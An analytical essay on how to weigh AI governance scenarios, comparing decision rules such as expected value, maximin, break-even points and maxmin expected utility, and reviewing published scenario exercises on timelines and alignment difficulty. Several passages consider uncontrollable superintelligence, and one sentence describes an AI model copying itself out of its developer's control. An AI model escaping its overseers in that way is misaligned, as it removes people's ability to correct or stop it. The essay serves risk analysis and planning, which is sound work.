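People use scenarios to imagine a wider range of futures, to test a plan, and to choose between plans. Much of the dispute over attaching probabilities comes from treating these three uses as one.

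Attaching probabilities does the most harm when scenarios are meant to stretch planners' imagination. A group that has to estimate odds early on may discard a strange possibility before anyone has worked out its consequences. Wright and Goodwin warn that people tend to give unprecedented events a probability of zero or close to it, often without noticing. Shell's best-known success came from taking the possibility of an oil crisis seriously enough to prepare for one, which gave it an advantage over its rivals when the crisis came in the 1970s. Detailed stories suit this purpose well, and planners lose nothing by leaving out the probabilities, which would be tiny anyway.

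Testing a plan means looking for the conditions in which it fails. An analyst can discover that licensing does badly under short timelines without knowing how likely short timelines are. Probabilities become useful at the next step, when a government has to decide which weaknesses are worth fixing.

Probabilities help most when the analyst is choosing between plans, because that choice requires weighing gains in some cells against losses in others. If the analyst leaves probabilities out, the trade-off is still made, either by a rule such as maximin or by the reader's intuition.

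*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) suggests that different kinds of scenario suit different uses. The study evaluated "scenario discovery", in which a computer runs a model many times and then looks for the sets of conditions in which a policy misses its goals. Each set becomes a scenario. In interviews, experts found traditional qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for working out what a problem involves. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices.

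Parker and colleagues also ran two experiments on how to describe the computer-derived scenarios. Combining several inputs into one can often make the description of a policy's failures simpler and more accurate. For example, instead of giving separate limits for the years until AGI and the years needed to set up a regulator, the description could be that licensing fails when AGI arrives before the regulator is set up. Users preferred such combinations, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind, as these two are. Neither the experiments nor the interviews tested the effect of adding probabilities.

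Millett says planners should use probabilities when their organisation has enough time and money, a team that is comfortable with probabilities as degrees of belief, and managers who understand the limits of these probabilities. Those are practical conditions for using probabilities well, but whether they are worth using depends more on what they are used for. Calling a goal robust in order to give it priority over other goals is a choice between plans.

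### Scoring first and adding probabilities afterwards

An analyst can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by doing the work in a particular order. Lempert and colleagues contrast "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and analysts then rank the policies, with "assess-risk-of-policy", in which analysts start from the policies and look for the uncertainties that matter for those policies.

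Both approaches can use the same computer runs. Suppose an analyst runs a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Under predict-then-act, the analyst weights the runs by probability and reports each policy's expected result. Under the alternative, the analyst sorts the runs by whether a policy did well or badly, describes what the bad runs have in common, and looks for a cheap way to guard against them. The analyst then uses probabilities at the end, to describe the risks that remain.

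This order can greatly reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. In a climate study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of highly variable weather. If any score below 5 in the worked table counts as failure, verification fails only under short timelines with hard alignment. A panel considering verification can therefore concentrate on how likely that scenario is and whether adding an incident-response service would help there.

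Lempert and colleagues also distinguish two uses of probability. One is to make a factual claim, such as that one amount of warming is more likely than another. The other is to summarise results, such as by saying that one policy beats another whenever a certain outcome has more than a given chance. The second use doesn't require anyone to believe a particular number, but readers may mistake it for a claim about how likely the outcome is.

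Lempert and colleagues don't claim their approach is free of subjective judgement. Analysts still choose the models, the input ranges and the list of policies. Lempert and colleagues also accept that predict-then-act takes fewer resources, and is probably more useful, when scientists understand a problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

When experts score a grid by hand, the order of scoring and estimating probabilities needs the same kind of safeguard as a satisficing threshold. A separate group should estimate the probabilities without seeing the scores, so that nobody can choose probabilities to favour a preferred goal. The scorers shouldn't see the probabilities either, because they may take less care over a cell that the other group considers unlikely. If the panel publishes the unweighted scores next to the weighted totals, a reader who rejects the probabilities can replace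 them or use a different rule.

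## Using partial probabilities: break-even points, rankings and ranges

People who can't give every cell a probability may still be sure that one probability is above a certain level, that one cell is more likely than another, or that the chance of short timelines is between 0.4 and 0.8. An analyst can use each of these judgments without turning it into a single estimate.

### Break-even points

A *break-even point* is the probability at which two goals have the same expected value. To find one, the analyst fixes all the probabilities but one. Suppose the chance of short timelines is 0.7, the chance of easy alignment is an unknown number e, and the two are independent. The four cells of the worked table, in order, then have probabilities of 0.3e, 0.3(1 − e), 0.7e and 0.7(1 − e). Multiplying these by the scores and adding up gives:

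state-led project = 7.5e + 0.3

verification = 1.2e + 3.8

The state-led project and verification have equal expected value when 6.3e = 3.5, so e is 5/9, or about 0.56. The state-led project has the higher expected value only when e is above that. The other two goals score lower than verification for every value of e.

The panel now only has to decide whether the chance of easy alignment is above or below 0.56. Experts who put it at 0.6 and 0.95 disagree a great deal about alignment, but they don't need to resolve this because they both support the state-led project. If their estimates were 0.5 and 0.6, they would support different goals, but neither would lose much by accepting the other's, since verification leads by 0.35 points at 0.5 and the state-led project leads by 0.28 at 0.6.

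Sometimes the break-even point is so low that almost everyone's estimate is above it. The economist Chad Jones argues in a Stanford GSB article (2026) that even a 1 per cent risk from AI would justify action on a large economic scale. If he is right, people who put the risk at 5 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent don't need to resolve their disagreement before acting.

The figure of 0.56 depends on the 0.7 chosen for short timelines. The table below gives the chance of easy alignment above which the state-led project beats all three rivals.

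| Chance of short timelines | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of easy alignment needed | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

On a graph, these points form a line that separates the estimates favouring the project from the rest, much like Robalino and Lempert's map for carbon policies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws similar lines for two states racing to build superintelligence, with the gap between their capabilities on one axis and the risk of catastrophe on the other. Above a state's line, the risk is high enough that pausing is its best response. Each state has one such line for when its rival keeps racing, so the risk that justifies a pause depends partly on what the rival does.

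Planners can apply the same idea to the states of the world. Helgeson describes a simplified example based on Boston's water supply, where the aim was a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. The analysts worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that target. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had to estimate the probability of only those two categories. However, the dividing line applies to only one policy, and a larger reservoir would need a new line, just as 0.56 is the dividing line for only one pair of goals.

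Errors in the scores also carry over to the break-even point. If verification scored 3 instead of 2 under short timelines and hard alignment, the break-even point would rise from 0.56 to 0.60.

Disagreements about values can move the break-even point much further. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth from AI that can do all economically valuable work. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop such AI if any risk remained. That result can reverse if more consumption can keep increasing welfare without limit. Bostrom (2026) considers mainly the interests of people who already exist, who will otherwise die, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. People with such different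 values could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the risk is worth accepting.

### Ranking the cells

A panel may be able to rank the cells by likelihood without giving any numbers. Suppose it agrees only on this order, from most to least likely, with ties allowed: short timelines with easy alignment, short timelines with hard alignment, long timelines with easy alignment, and long timelines with hard alignment.

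Many sets of probabilities fit this order, but with a method that Kmietowicz and Pearman helped to develop, the analyst has to check only four. These sets assign a probability of 1 to the top cell, one half to each of the top two, one third to each of the top three, and one quarter to each of the four. A goal's expected values under these sets are the running averages of its scores, taken in the panel's order. For the state-led project, the scores in order are 9, 0, 5 and 1, so the running averages are 9, 4.5, 4.67 and 3.75.

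Four cases are enough because every other set of probabilities in this order is a weighted average of them. For example, the analyst's original probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12 fit the ranking, and they are an average of the four cases with weights of 0.14, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.48. Applying those weights to the project's running averages gives 4.80, the expected value found earlier. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so the lowest running average is the lowest expected value that the ranking allows.

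| Goal | Top cell | Top two | Top three | All four | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.33 | 5.25 | 2.00 |
| Verification | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Incident response | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| State-led project | 9.00 | 4.50 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The state-led project has the best guaranteed minimum, so ranking the scenarios by probability is enough to favour it, even though it came last under maximin. The project also matches or beats incident response in all four cases, so it does at least as well under any probabilities that fit the ranking. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* uses inequalities like these to order the options at least partially by expected utility.

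The comparison with verification is less clear. The project is ahead in the first three cases, but verification leads by 5.00 to 3.75 if all the cells are equally likely. Equal probabilities fit any ranking that allows ties, so a ranking alone cannot exclude them. The panel could exclude them by also judging that long timelines with hard alignment has a probability below about 0.087. The project would then beat verification under every remaining set of probabilities.

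The panel also has to be able to defend the order. If it swaps the middle two cells, so that long timelines with easy alignment comes second, verification's minimum rises to 4.00 while the project's stays at 3.75, and verification ranks above the project.

### Ranges and maxmin expected utility

Panels can also give a probability range for each axis. Suppose the chance of short timelines is between 0.4 and 0.8, the chance of easy alignment is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the two are independent. Each goal's lowest and highest expected values then occur where both chances are at an end of their range, so there are again four cases to check.

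| Goal | Short 0.4, easy 0.3 | Short 0.4, easy 0.7 | Short 0.8, easy 0.3 | Short 0.8, easy 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 5.62 | 6.18 | 2.94 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| Verification | 5.42 | 5.18 | 3.74 | 4.46 | 3.74 |
| Incident response | 3.72 | 3.88 | 3.44 | 3.76 | 3.44 |
| State-led project | 2.40 | 4.80 | 2.60 | 5.80 | 2.40 |

Verification has the highest minimum. Choosing it for that reason follows the rule of *maxmin expected utility*, which selects the goal whose lowest expected value across all admissible estimates is highest. With a single estimate, this is the same as maximizing expected value. If every possible set of probabilities is admissible, it becomes maximin, because for each goal one of those sets puts all the probability on the scenario where it does worst.

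*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule a foundation like the one Savage gave expected value. The paper starts from another of Ellsberg's puzzles. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains this, because black and red can't both have a probability below one half. A person who considers a range of probabilities for urn B and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility would make these choices.

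Their theorem lists five conditions on a person's preferences, which hold exactly when the person behaves as if applying the rule to some set of probabilities. Three are standard. The fourth, *certainty independence*, weakens one of the usual axioms. It requires only that mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure outcome does not change which is preferred. The fifth, *uncertainty aversion*, is the condition on coin tosses that singled out maximin among Milnor's rules. A bet on black from urn B might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on red, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

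Some researchers question whether this kind of caution is rational. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to justify Ellsberg's choices. Nehring proposes that people aim for robustness instead, and argues that a robust choice may legitimately depend on which other options are available, as it does under minimax regret.

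The theorem also doesn't specify which set of probabilities to use, and assuming independence affects the result. Short timelines with hard alignment have a probability of at most 0.56 if the two are independent, but could have one as high as 0.7 if they are not. Without the assumption, verification's minimum falls to 2.90 and incident response ranks first with 3.30.

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) gives a more extreme example. A person must guess the colour and shape of an object drawn from a container. It is black with a probability of 0.7 and spherical with a probability of 0.6, and nobody knows how colour and shape are related. Guessing "white and spherical" pays 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong. If colour and shape are independent, this is the best guess, with an expected value of about 56. Without that assumption, there may be no white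 spheres, and the expected value of this guess could be anything from −50 to 127. Maxmin expected utility selects "black and cylindrical", which guarantees an expected value of at least 0.1 but can't offer more than 3.4.

### Permitting any goal that is best on some estimate

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test called *E-admissibility*. A goal passes if it has the highest expected value under at least one admissible estimate. With the ranges above, licensing passes because it is best when the chance of short timelines is 0.4. Verification and the state-led project pass because each is best in one of the cases where that chance is 0.8. Only incident response fails, since verification has a higher expected value under every admissible estimate.

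A test called *maximality* removes a goal only if the same rival beats it under every probability being considered. A goal that is never best can still pass if no single rival always beats it. Incident response fails here because it always loses to the same rival. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with five other criteria.

Levi's test requires no assumption about how cautious to be, but three of the four goals pass it. To choose among them, Levi sets the probabilities aside and applies maximin. Verification wins because its worst score is 2, compared with 1 for licensing and 0 for the project.

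Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin objected that the test can exclude a safe compromise. In an example that Pittarelli retells, a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two risky options are each best under some estimate in that range, but either could have an expected value as low as −197. A third option never has an expected value below 0, yet it fails the test because it is not the best under any estimate in the range. A government might well want the third option, and maxmin expected utility selects it.

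### When the most extreme estimates decide

Maxmin expected utility ranks each goal by its least favourable estimate, however few people believe that estimate. If one expert persuades the panel to raise the upper limit for short timelines from 0.8 to 0.9, verification's minimum drops to 3.32 and the rule selects incident response, whose minimum is 3.37. Pittarelli illustrates the problem with two options, one with an expected value between 4.8 and 6 and the other between 4.7 and 950. The rule selects the first, although most people would probably prefer the second.

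One remedy is to give the highest expected value some weight too. Farber's rule, which is related to the Hurwicz rule, can do this. With the original ranges, licensing ranks above verification once that weight exceeds about 0.51. But the result still depends only on the lowest and highest expected values.

Another approach is to weight the estimates by how much confidence the panel has in them. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, compare several ways of doing this. The simplest multiplies each expected value by a confidence weight and adds up the results. As Savage objected, this amounts to using a single averaged estimate, so it can't express a preference for bets with better evidence behind them, such as the bets on urn A. Other methods can, but they also need numerical weights, which may be no easier to defend than the probabilities.

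Bradley and colleagues therefore favour a model by Brian Hill that only requires the panel to rank ranges by how confident it is in them. The panel starts with its best estimate and surrounds it with wider and wider ranges, becoming more confident at each step that the range contains the truth. The stakes of the decision determine which range to use. Someone deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket can rely on a rough guess about the chance of being caught, but someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should use a range that deserves much more confidence.

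The next table applies maxmin expected utility to three such ranges, centred on 0.7 for short timelines and 0.6 for easy alignment, and lists each goal's lowest expected value.

| Confidence required | Chance of short timelines | Chance of easy alignment | Licensing | Verification | Incident response | State-led project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.12 | 4.52 | 3.72 | 4.80 |
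| Medium | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.7 | 3.30 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| High | 0.5–0.9 | 0.3–0.9 | 2.27 | 3.32 | 3.37 | 2.45 |

The state-led project ranks first on the best estimate, verification on the medium range, and incident response on the wide range. Decisions about catastrophic risks from AI surely have high stakes, so under Hill's model we would use the wide range, where extreme estimates again determine the result. The model therefore only partly resolves the objection in this field.

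Its clearer advantage is that experts judge how wide a range must be to justify a given level of confidence, while officials separately decide how much confidence the decision requires. Under plain maxmin expected utility, a wide range might reflect weak evidence or a cautious panel, and readers can't tell which.

The IPCC already reports some findings in a suitable form. In its fifth assessment, for example, it expressed medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was very unlikely (a chance of at most 10 per cent) to cause more than 6°C of eventual warming. Bradley and colleagues recommend giving more than one range for the same question where possible. In a made-up example, they pair a chance below 10 per cent at medium confidence with one below 20 per cent at high confidence. An AI panel could do the same for the chance of AGI before its cutoff date.

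*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply a later version of the proposal coherently, and that trying to do so could mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a comment that also advised against adopting the proposal. They say they aim to incrementally tidy language the IPCC already uses.

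They had themselves pointed out that two groups of experts may mean different things by "high confidence", and that there is no common scale for checking whether they do. A scenario grid is vulnerable to this problem if one group estimates timelines and another estimates alignment difficulty. If the alignment group uses the term more cautiously, it will give a wider range for the same evidence, and goals that do badly when alignment is hard will look worse than they should.

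## Which rules published AI scenario exercises have used

Few published AI scenario exercises give even probability ranges. Most describe several futures, discuss how policies would do in each, and recommend some of those policies without naming a decision rule. Readers have to infer the rule from how the researchers compared the policies.

Formal models use clearer decision rules than the scenario exercises below, but they compare fewer options. Growiec and Prettner, for example, use expected welfare to judge only whether the benefits of very capable AI are worth a risk of extinction. The scenario exercises compare broader strategies or longer lists of policies, and none assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

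### Three strategies across timelines and alignment difficulty

The closest published match to the worked table is the study that Martin, Bullock and Katzke posted in December 2024. They compare three strategies:

- **Cooperative Development** uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead and to spread defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI becomes widespread.
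- **Strategic Advantage** means that the United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first.
- **Global Moratorium** slows or halts the development of AI above a certain level of capability, through international control of large training runs and the chips they need.

These roughly correspond to licensing, the state-led project and verification in the worked table, although verification covers only the means of checking a halt.

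One axis is the time until AI can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Short timelines are under 5 years, medium ones 5 to 20, and long ones over 20. The other axis is a ten-point scale of alignment difficulty. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, methods that are still experimental would work. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

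The study uses a coloured chart and accompanying text to show the preferred strategy in each region, and contains no scores. Martin, Bullock and Katzke judge outcomes by a ranked list of priorities: first avoiding extinction and futures full of suffering, then avoiding permanent authoritarian rule, and last keeping room for moral and political progress. Because this list only ranks outcomes, it can't be used to calculate averages or regrets.

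The comparison also leaves out how likely governments are to adopt each strategy. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest, but they treat all three as feasible in principle, as does the worked table.

The chart depends more heavily on another assumption, that someone who hasn't yet considered timelines or alignment difficulty would be roughly indifferent between the strategies. Martin, Bullock and Katzke call this unrealistic and use it only to isolate the effect of the two axes. A reader who strongly dislikes Strategic Advantage because it could start a war should still dislike it, but somewhat less if timelines are short and alignment is easy.

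This makes the chart unsuitable for choosing an overall winner. If initial indifference means that the strategies are equally good on average across the regions, they tie under expected value by assumption. We could impose the same tie on the worked table by subtracting each goal's average from its scores. Licensing and verification both score 8 under long timelines and hard alignment, but after the subtraction verification would lead there by 3 to 2.75, only because its original average was lower.

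### Rankings reconstructed from the text

The table below, which does not appear in the study, turns the written verdicts into rankings and omits lower places that can't be determined from the text. "Cooperation", "Advantage" and "Moratorium" stand for the three strategies.

| Timelines | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Advantage, then Moratorium, then Cooperation | Advantage and Moratorium tie, then Cooperation | Moratorium, then the other two |
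| Medium | Cooperation | Cooperation, then Advantage | Moratorium, then the other two |
| Long | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

Two of the medium-timeline cells are close calls. If alignment is hard, the preference for a moratorium is clearest when AI is less than ten years away. If alignment is moderately difficult, the case for Strategic Advantage is strongest at levels 5 and 6, where ordinary regulation may not make developers careful enough.

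Maximin, the Hurwicz rule, expected value and minimax regret don't work with rankings made separately in each cell. Dominance does, but it eliminates no strategies here because each one ranks first in at least one cell.

An analyst could count how often each goal comes first. Cooperative Development comes first in five of the nine cells. If the tie counts as half for each side, the moratorium has 2.5 first places and Strategic Advantage has 1.5. But the count depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios into cells. Martin, Bullock and Katzke suggest that extremely short timelines, such as AI by 2027, might call for a moratorium even if alignment is easy. If those timelines get their own row, with the moratorium first in all three cells, the moratorium has 5.5 first places out of twelve and Cooperative Development still has five.

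Martin, Bullock and Katzke sometimes judge whether a strategy is viable at all, and a satisficing rule can apply that standard across cells. They call a moratorium the only viable strategy when alignment is very hard, unless timelines are long, and they rule out Cooperative Development when timelines are very short. By that threshold, the moratorium passes in every cell, Strategic Advantage fails in two, and Cooperative Development fails in the same two and perhaps in the rest of the short-timeline row. Counting first places in the original nine verdicts therefore favours Cooperative Development, while counting passes favours a moratorium, so someone could call either one robust.

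### What happens when the cell is unknown

A reader of the study objected that Cooperative Development is the better choice only when alignment is extremely likely to be easy, because misaligned AI would do far more damage than an unnecessary pause. This is an expected-value argument. Suppose that choosing cooperation over a moratorium loses L points if alignment is hard, and choosing a moratorium over cooperation loses D points if alignment is easy. If p is the chance of hard alignment, the moratorium has the higher expected value when:

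p > D / (D + L)

If L is nine times as large as D, the moratorium wins whenever the chance of hard alignment is above 10 per cent.

One of the three researchers replied that the study's preferences are conditional. Each verdict is the best strategy for someone certain of both the timeline and the difficulty of alignment. The researcher agreed that using full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more than the chart does, especially if short timelines or hard alignment had a substantial probability. The researcher gave no probabilities, so the reply doesn't establish that a moratorium would come first overall.

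It also includes the opposing argument that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose their lead and someone else might build dangerous AI before any defences existed. A moratorium is also less likely to be adopted than the other two strategies.

Adding this to the calculation changes it a great deal. Let L be 9 and D be 1, and suppose an attempted moratorium succeeds one time in five. If it fails, it does 5 points worse than cooperation when alignment is easy and no worse when alignment is hard. Attempting it then has the higher expected value when:

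p × 0.2 × 9 > (1 − p) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5)

This holds when p is above 0.70, so the break-even chance of hard alignment has risen from 10 to 70 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the break-even point can depend on the chance of success, which the chart leaves out.

### The value of being able to switch

Martin, Bullock and Katzke come closest to an overall recommendation when they suggest Cooperative Development as a default under uncertainty, provided circumstances allow it. They favor it partly because it has the fewest built-in risks and partly because it keeps other options open. Governments could turn it into a moratorium by gradually tightening controls on frontier models, or move to Strategic Advantage. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because arms races are difficult to stop and rivals would have lost trust. A moratorium could give way to cooperation,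 but if chips kept improving during the halt, AI might advance very quickly once it ended.

Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972) expressed a similar idea when they measured the robustness of an early decision as the share of acceptable outcomes still reachable after it. An ordinary scenario table can't represent this, because choosing a row is assumed to be final.

To see what flexibility might be worth, suppose people learn which cell of the worked table they are in and can then switch to the best goal there for a 1-point penalty. Only the state-led project is irreversible. People who start with licensing keep it under long timelines, where it scores 9 and 8. Under short timelines, they switch to the state-led project if alignment is easy, scoring 8 instead of 3, and to incident response if alignment is hard, scoring 2 instead of 1. The table shows the averages under equal weighting.

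| Goal chosen first | No switching | Switching in any cell | Switching only under long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 5.25 | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| Verification | 5.00 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Incident response | 3.75 | 6.50 | 5.50 |
| State-led project | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If switching is easy and always possible, the choice among the first three goals hardly matters, and the main mistake is starting with the irreversible one. But short timelines leave little time to notice a mistake and change course. If people can switch only under long timelines, being able to switch doesn't improve licensing's results, because licensing is already the best choice, or tied for best, under those timelines.

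The same problem weakens the case for Cooperative Development as a default. It is already the preferred strategy under long timelines, and under short ones there may be no time to switch to another strategy. Its flexibility is probably most useful under medium timelines with hard alignment, where governments could still turn cooperation into a moratorium.

Time alone can also make a switch necessary. Someone who has always expected this kind of AI in mid-2031 was in the medium row when the study appeared and is in the short row now. If alignment is easy, the preferred strategy for that person has changed from Cooperative Development to Strategic Advantage.

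An analyst can represent flexibility by scoring conditional plans. One row might be "start with cooperation, and move to a moratorium once AI can replace human researchers", using one of the triggers that Martin, Bullock and Katzke suggest. That row's score has to allow for the chance that the trigger comes too late or that governments ignore it.

### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, or CFG, built its scenarios from a much larger grid. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 experts. The result was five core scenarios:

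- **Plateau:** progress slows.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete for the lead.
- **Diplomacy:** an AI incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads countries to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems automate their own improvement.

CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility on its own terms. But discarding implausible combinations already involved some judgement about likelihood. The team also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but it makes policies against misuse look useful in a larger share of scenarios than they otherwise would.

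CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses the five scenarios to test policies and recommends twenty "robust policy options" for Europe. Seven staff members separately assessed more than forty candidate policies. They rated urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3. To assess robustness, they judged how each policy would perform in the five scenarios and noted any scenario where it could do harm. They also recorded their confidence in recommending each policy and voted for a top ten. CFG kept the twenty policies that performed strongly across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

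The published method has no formula for combining the five scenario judgements. To be included, a policy must help meaningfully in multiple futures, which resembles a satisficing threshold. The summary makes the stronger claim that every option performs well in all five. If at least three of the seven raters saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the policy as potentially controversial but did not automatically remove it, so the method is clearly not maximin.

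The report expresses its verdicts in words, and the table below gives three examples. The "CERN for AI" would be a jointly governed research institution with its own large computing resources. "Bridge powers" are technologically strong countries outside the US–China rivalry, such as Japan and Canada.

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified EU capital markets | Valuable | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
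| CERN for AI | Valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |
| Partnerships with bridge powers | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate |

CFG doesn't define an order for these words, but "moderate" is presumably the lowest. If so, maximin and a satisficing threshold of "valuable" both rank the partnerships last of the three. Expected value and minimax regret can't be applied, because nobody has said how much better "critical" is than "important".

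CFG also warns governments not to pick single options from the list, because many depend on one another. The CERN for AI, for example, needs computing capacity that another option would provide. But the raters assessed each option separately, and CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture these dependencies. The ratings therefore support a claim about individual policies, but not about the package CFG recommends, which the raters didn't assess.

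### Preparing for the most challenging scenarios

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a workshop for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the scenarios and the policies that came out of it. They combined five paths for AI capabilities up to 2030, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gave 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

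- AI progress stalls.
- AI advances rapidly but stays below human level in some key abilities.
- Two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control superintelligence.

They favoured extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and get less attention. They included two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, although they think human control of superintelligence is highly unlikely. Likelihood therefore had little influence on the selection. The fastest path, which ends in superintelligence by 2030, accounts for six of the 30 combinations but three of the five selected scenarios. Its share would be 20 per cent if all 30 combinations were weighted equally, but 60 per cent if only the selected five were.

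Cass-Beggs and da Mota list separate responses for each scenario and don't score any policy across all five. International cooperation is the main response in all three superintelligence scenarios, but it has a different purpose in each. It is meant to prevent war between rival powers in one, to ensure that a single superintelligence serves humanity in another, and to stop anyone building an uncontrollable system in the third. A treaty that achieves one of these aims might do nothing for the others, so cooperation could look robust even if no particular treaty is. A panel would therefore have to specify the treaty before scoring it.

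Their central recommendation is that governments prepare for the full range of scenarios, especially the fastest and most challenging. They write that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent, the consequences would be so large that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan. This argument differs from maximin because it uses a probability, which maximin would ignore.

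The argument is a persuasive case for some preparation, but it doesn't show how much is worthwhile or whether preparation should come before other goals. A policy that gains 10 points in a scenario with a 5 per cent chance is worth 0.5 points on average, less than the 0.95 points from a policy that gains 1 point in every other scenario. If the first policy gains 100 points, which is possible when human survival is at stake, it is worth 5 points on average and ranks higher. The ranking depends on how much good the preparation would do, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't estimate.

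### Planning for prevention to fail

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues for one goal, the capacity of companies and governments to coordinate when an AI disaster occurs. It accepts that prevention still has the higher expected value overall when the danger is existential, but argues that extra effort might now achieve more if it went towards coordination. These claims are compatible, since a town that rightly spends most of its fire budget on prevention may still gain most from buying its first fire engine. Supporting the second claim would require estimating what a little more of each would achieve, and the paper contains no scores or model runs.

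Its main proposal is a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Current company policies don't cover, for example, a scenario in which an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

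Such filings would be useful evidence for anyone completing a scenario table, who would otherwise have to guess what other actors intend to do after a policy fails.

The paper also argues that early, imperfect coordination "dominates" perfect coordination later. But it acknowledges that a registry could create false confidence, or that companies could file plans they cannot carry out. A hasty registry might therefore be worse in some scenarios than a better one later, so this isn't dominance in the strict sense. The case for starting early depends on judging that these failures are unlikely, or minor compared with the harm from delay.

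### Proposals for large-scale modelling

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends Robust Decision Making as an alternative to relying on forecasts, and other researchers have proposed building the computer models that the method needs. One design would simulate governments, companies, civil-society groups and users as separate agents, each with its own aims and rules of behaviour. Analysts would specify the uncertainties that nobody controls, the available policies, the results that people care about, and how the uncertainties and policies affect those results. A computer would then run tens of thousands of combinations and report results such as safety, economic growth and inequality separately instead of adding them into one score.

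Another proposal is an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to their own work. It would come with *signposts*, observable events after which an organisation switches to a plan it has already prepared. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might be one.

These are still proposals. No published study appears to have used such a model to compare AI governance goals.

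The method may be harder to apply to AI governance than its supporters expect. Robalino and Lempert could check the inputs of their carbon model against past data. There is much less history to show how states would behave in a race for superintelligence or whether they would keep to a treaty against it. Running a model thousands of times doesn't help much if every run relies on the same wrong assumption about how companies respond to a licensing law. If several think tanks adapted the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes instead of the different ones they make now.

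A related weakness of signposts is that they may become visible only when it is already time to act, because governments and companies have reasons to hide their most important advances. Organisations would then have to prepare many responses beforehand, most of which they would never use.
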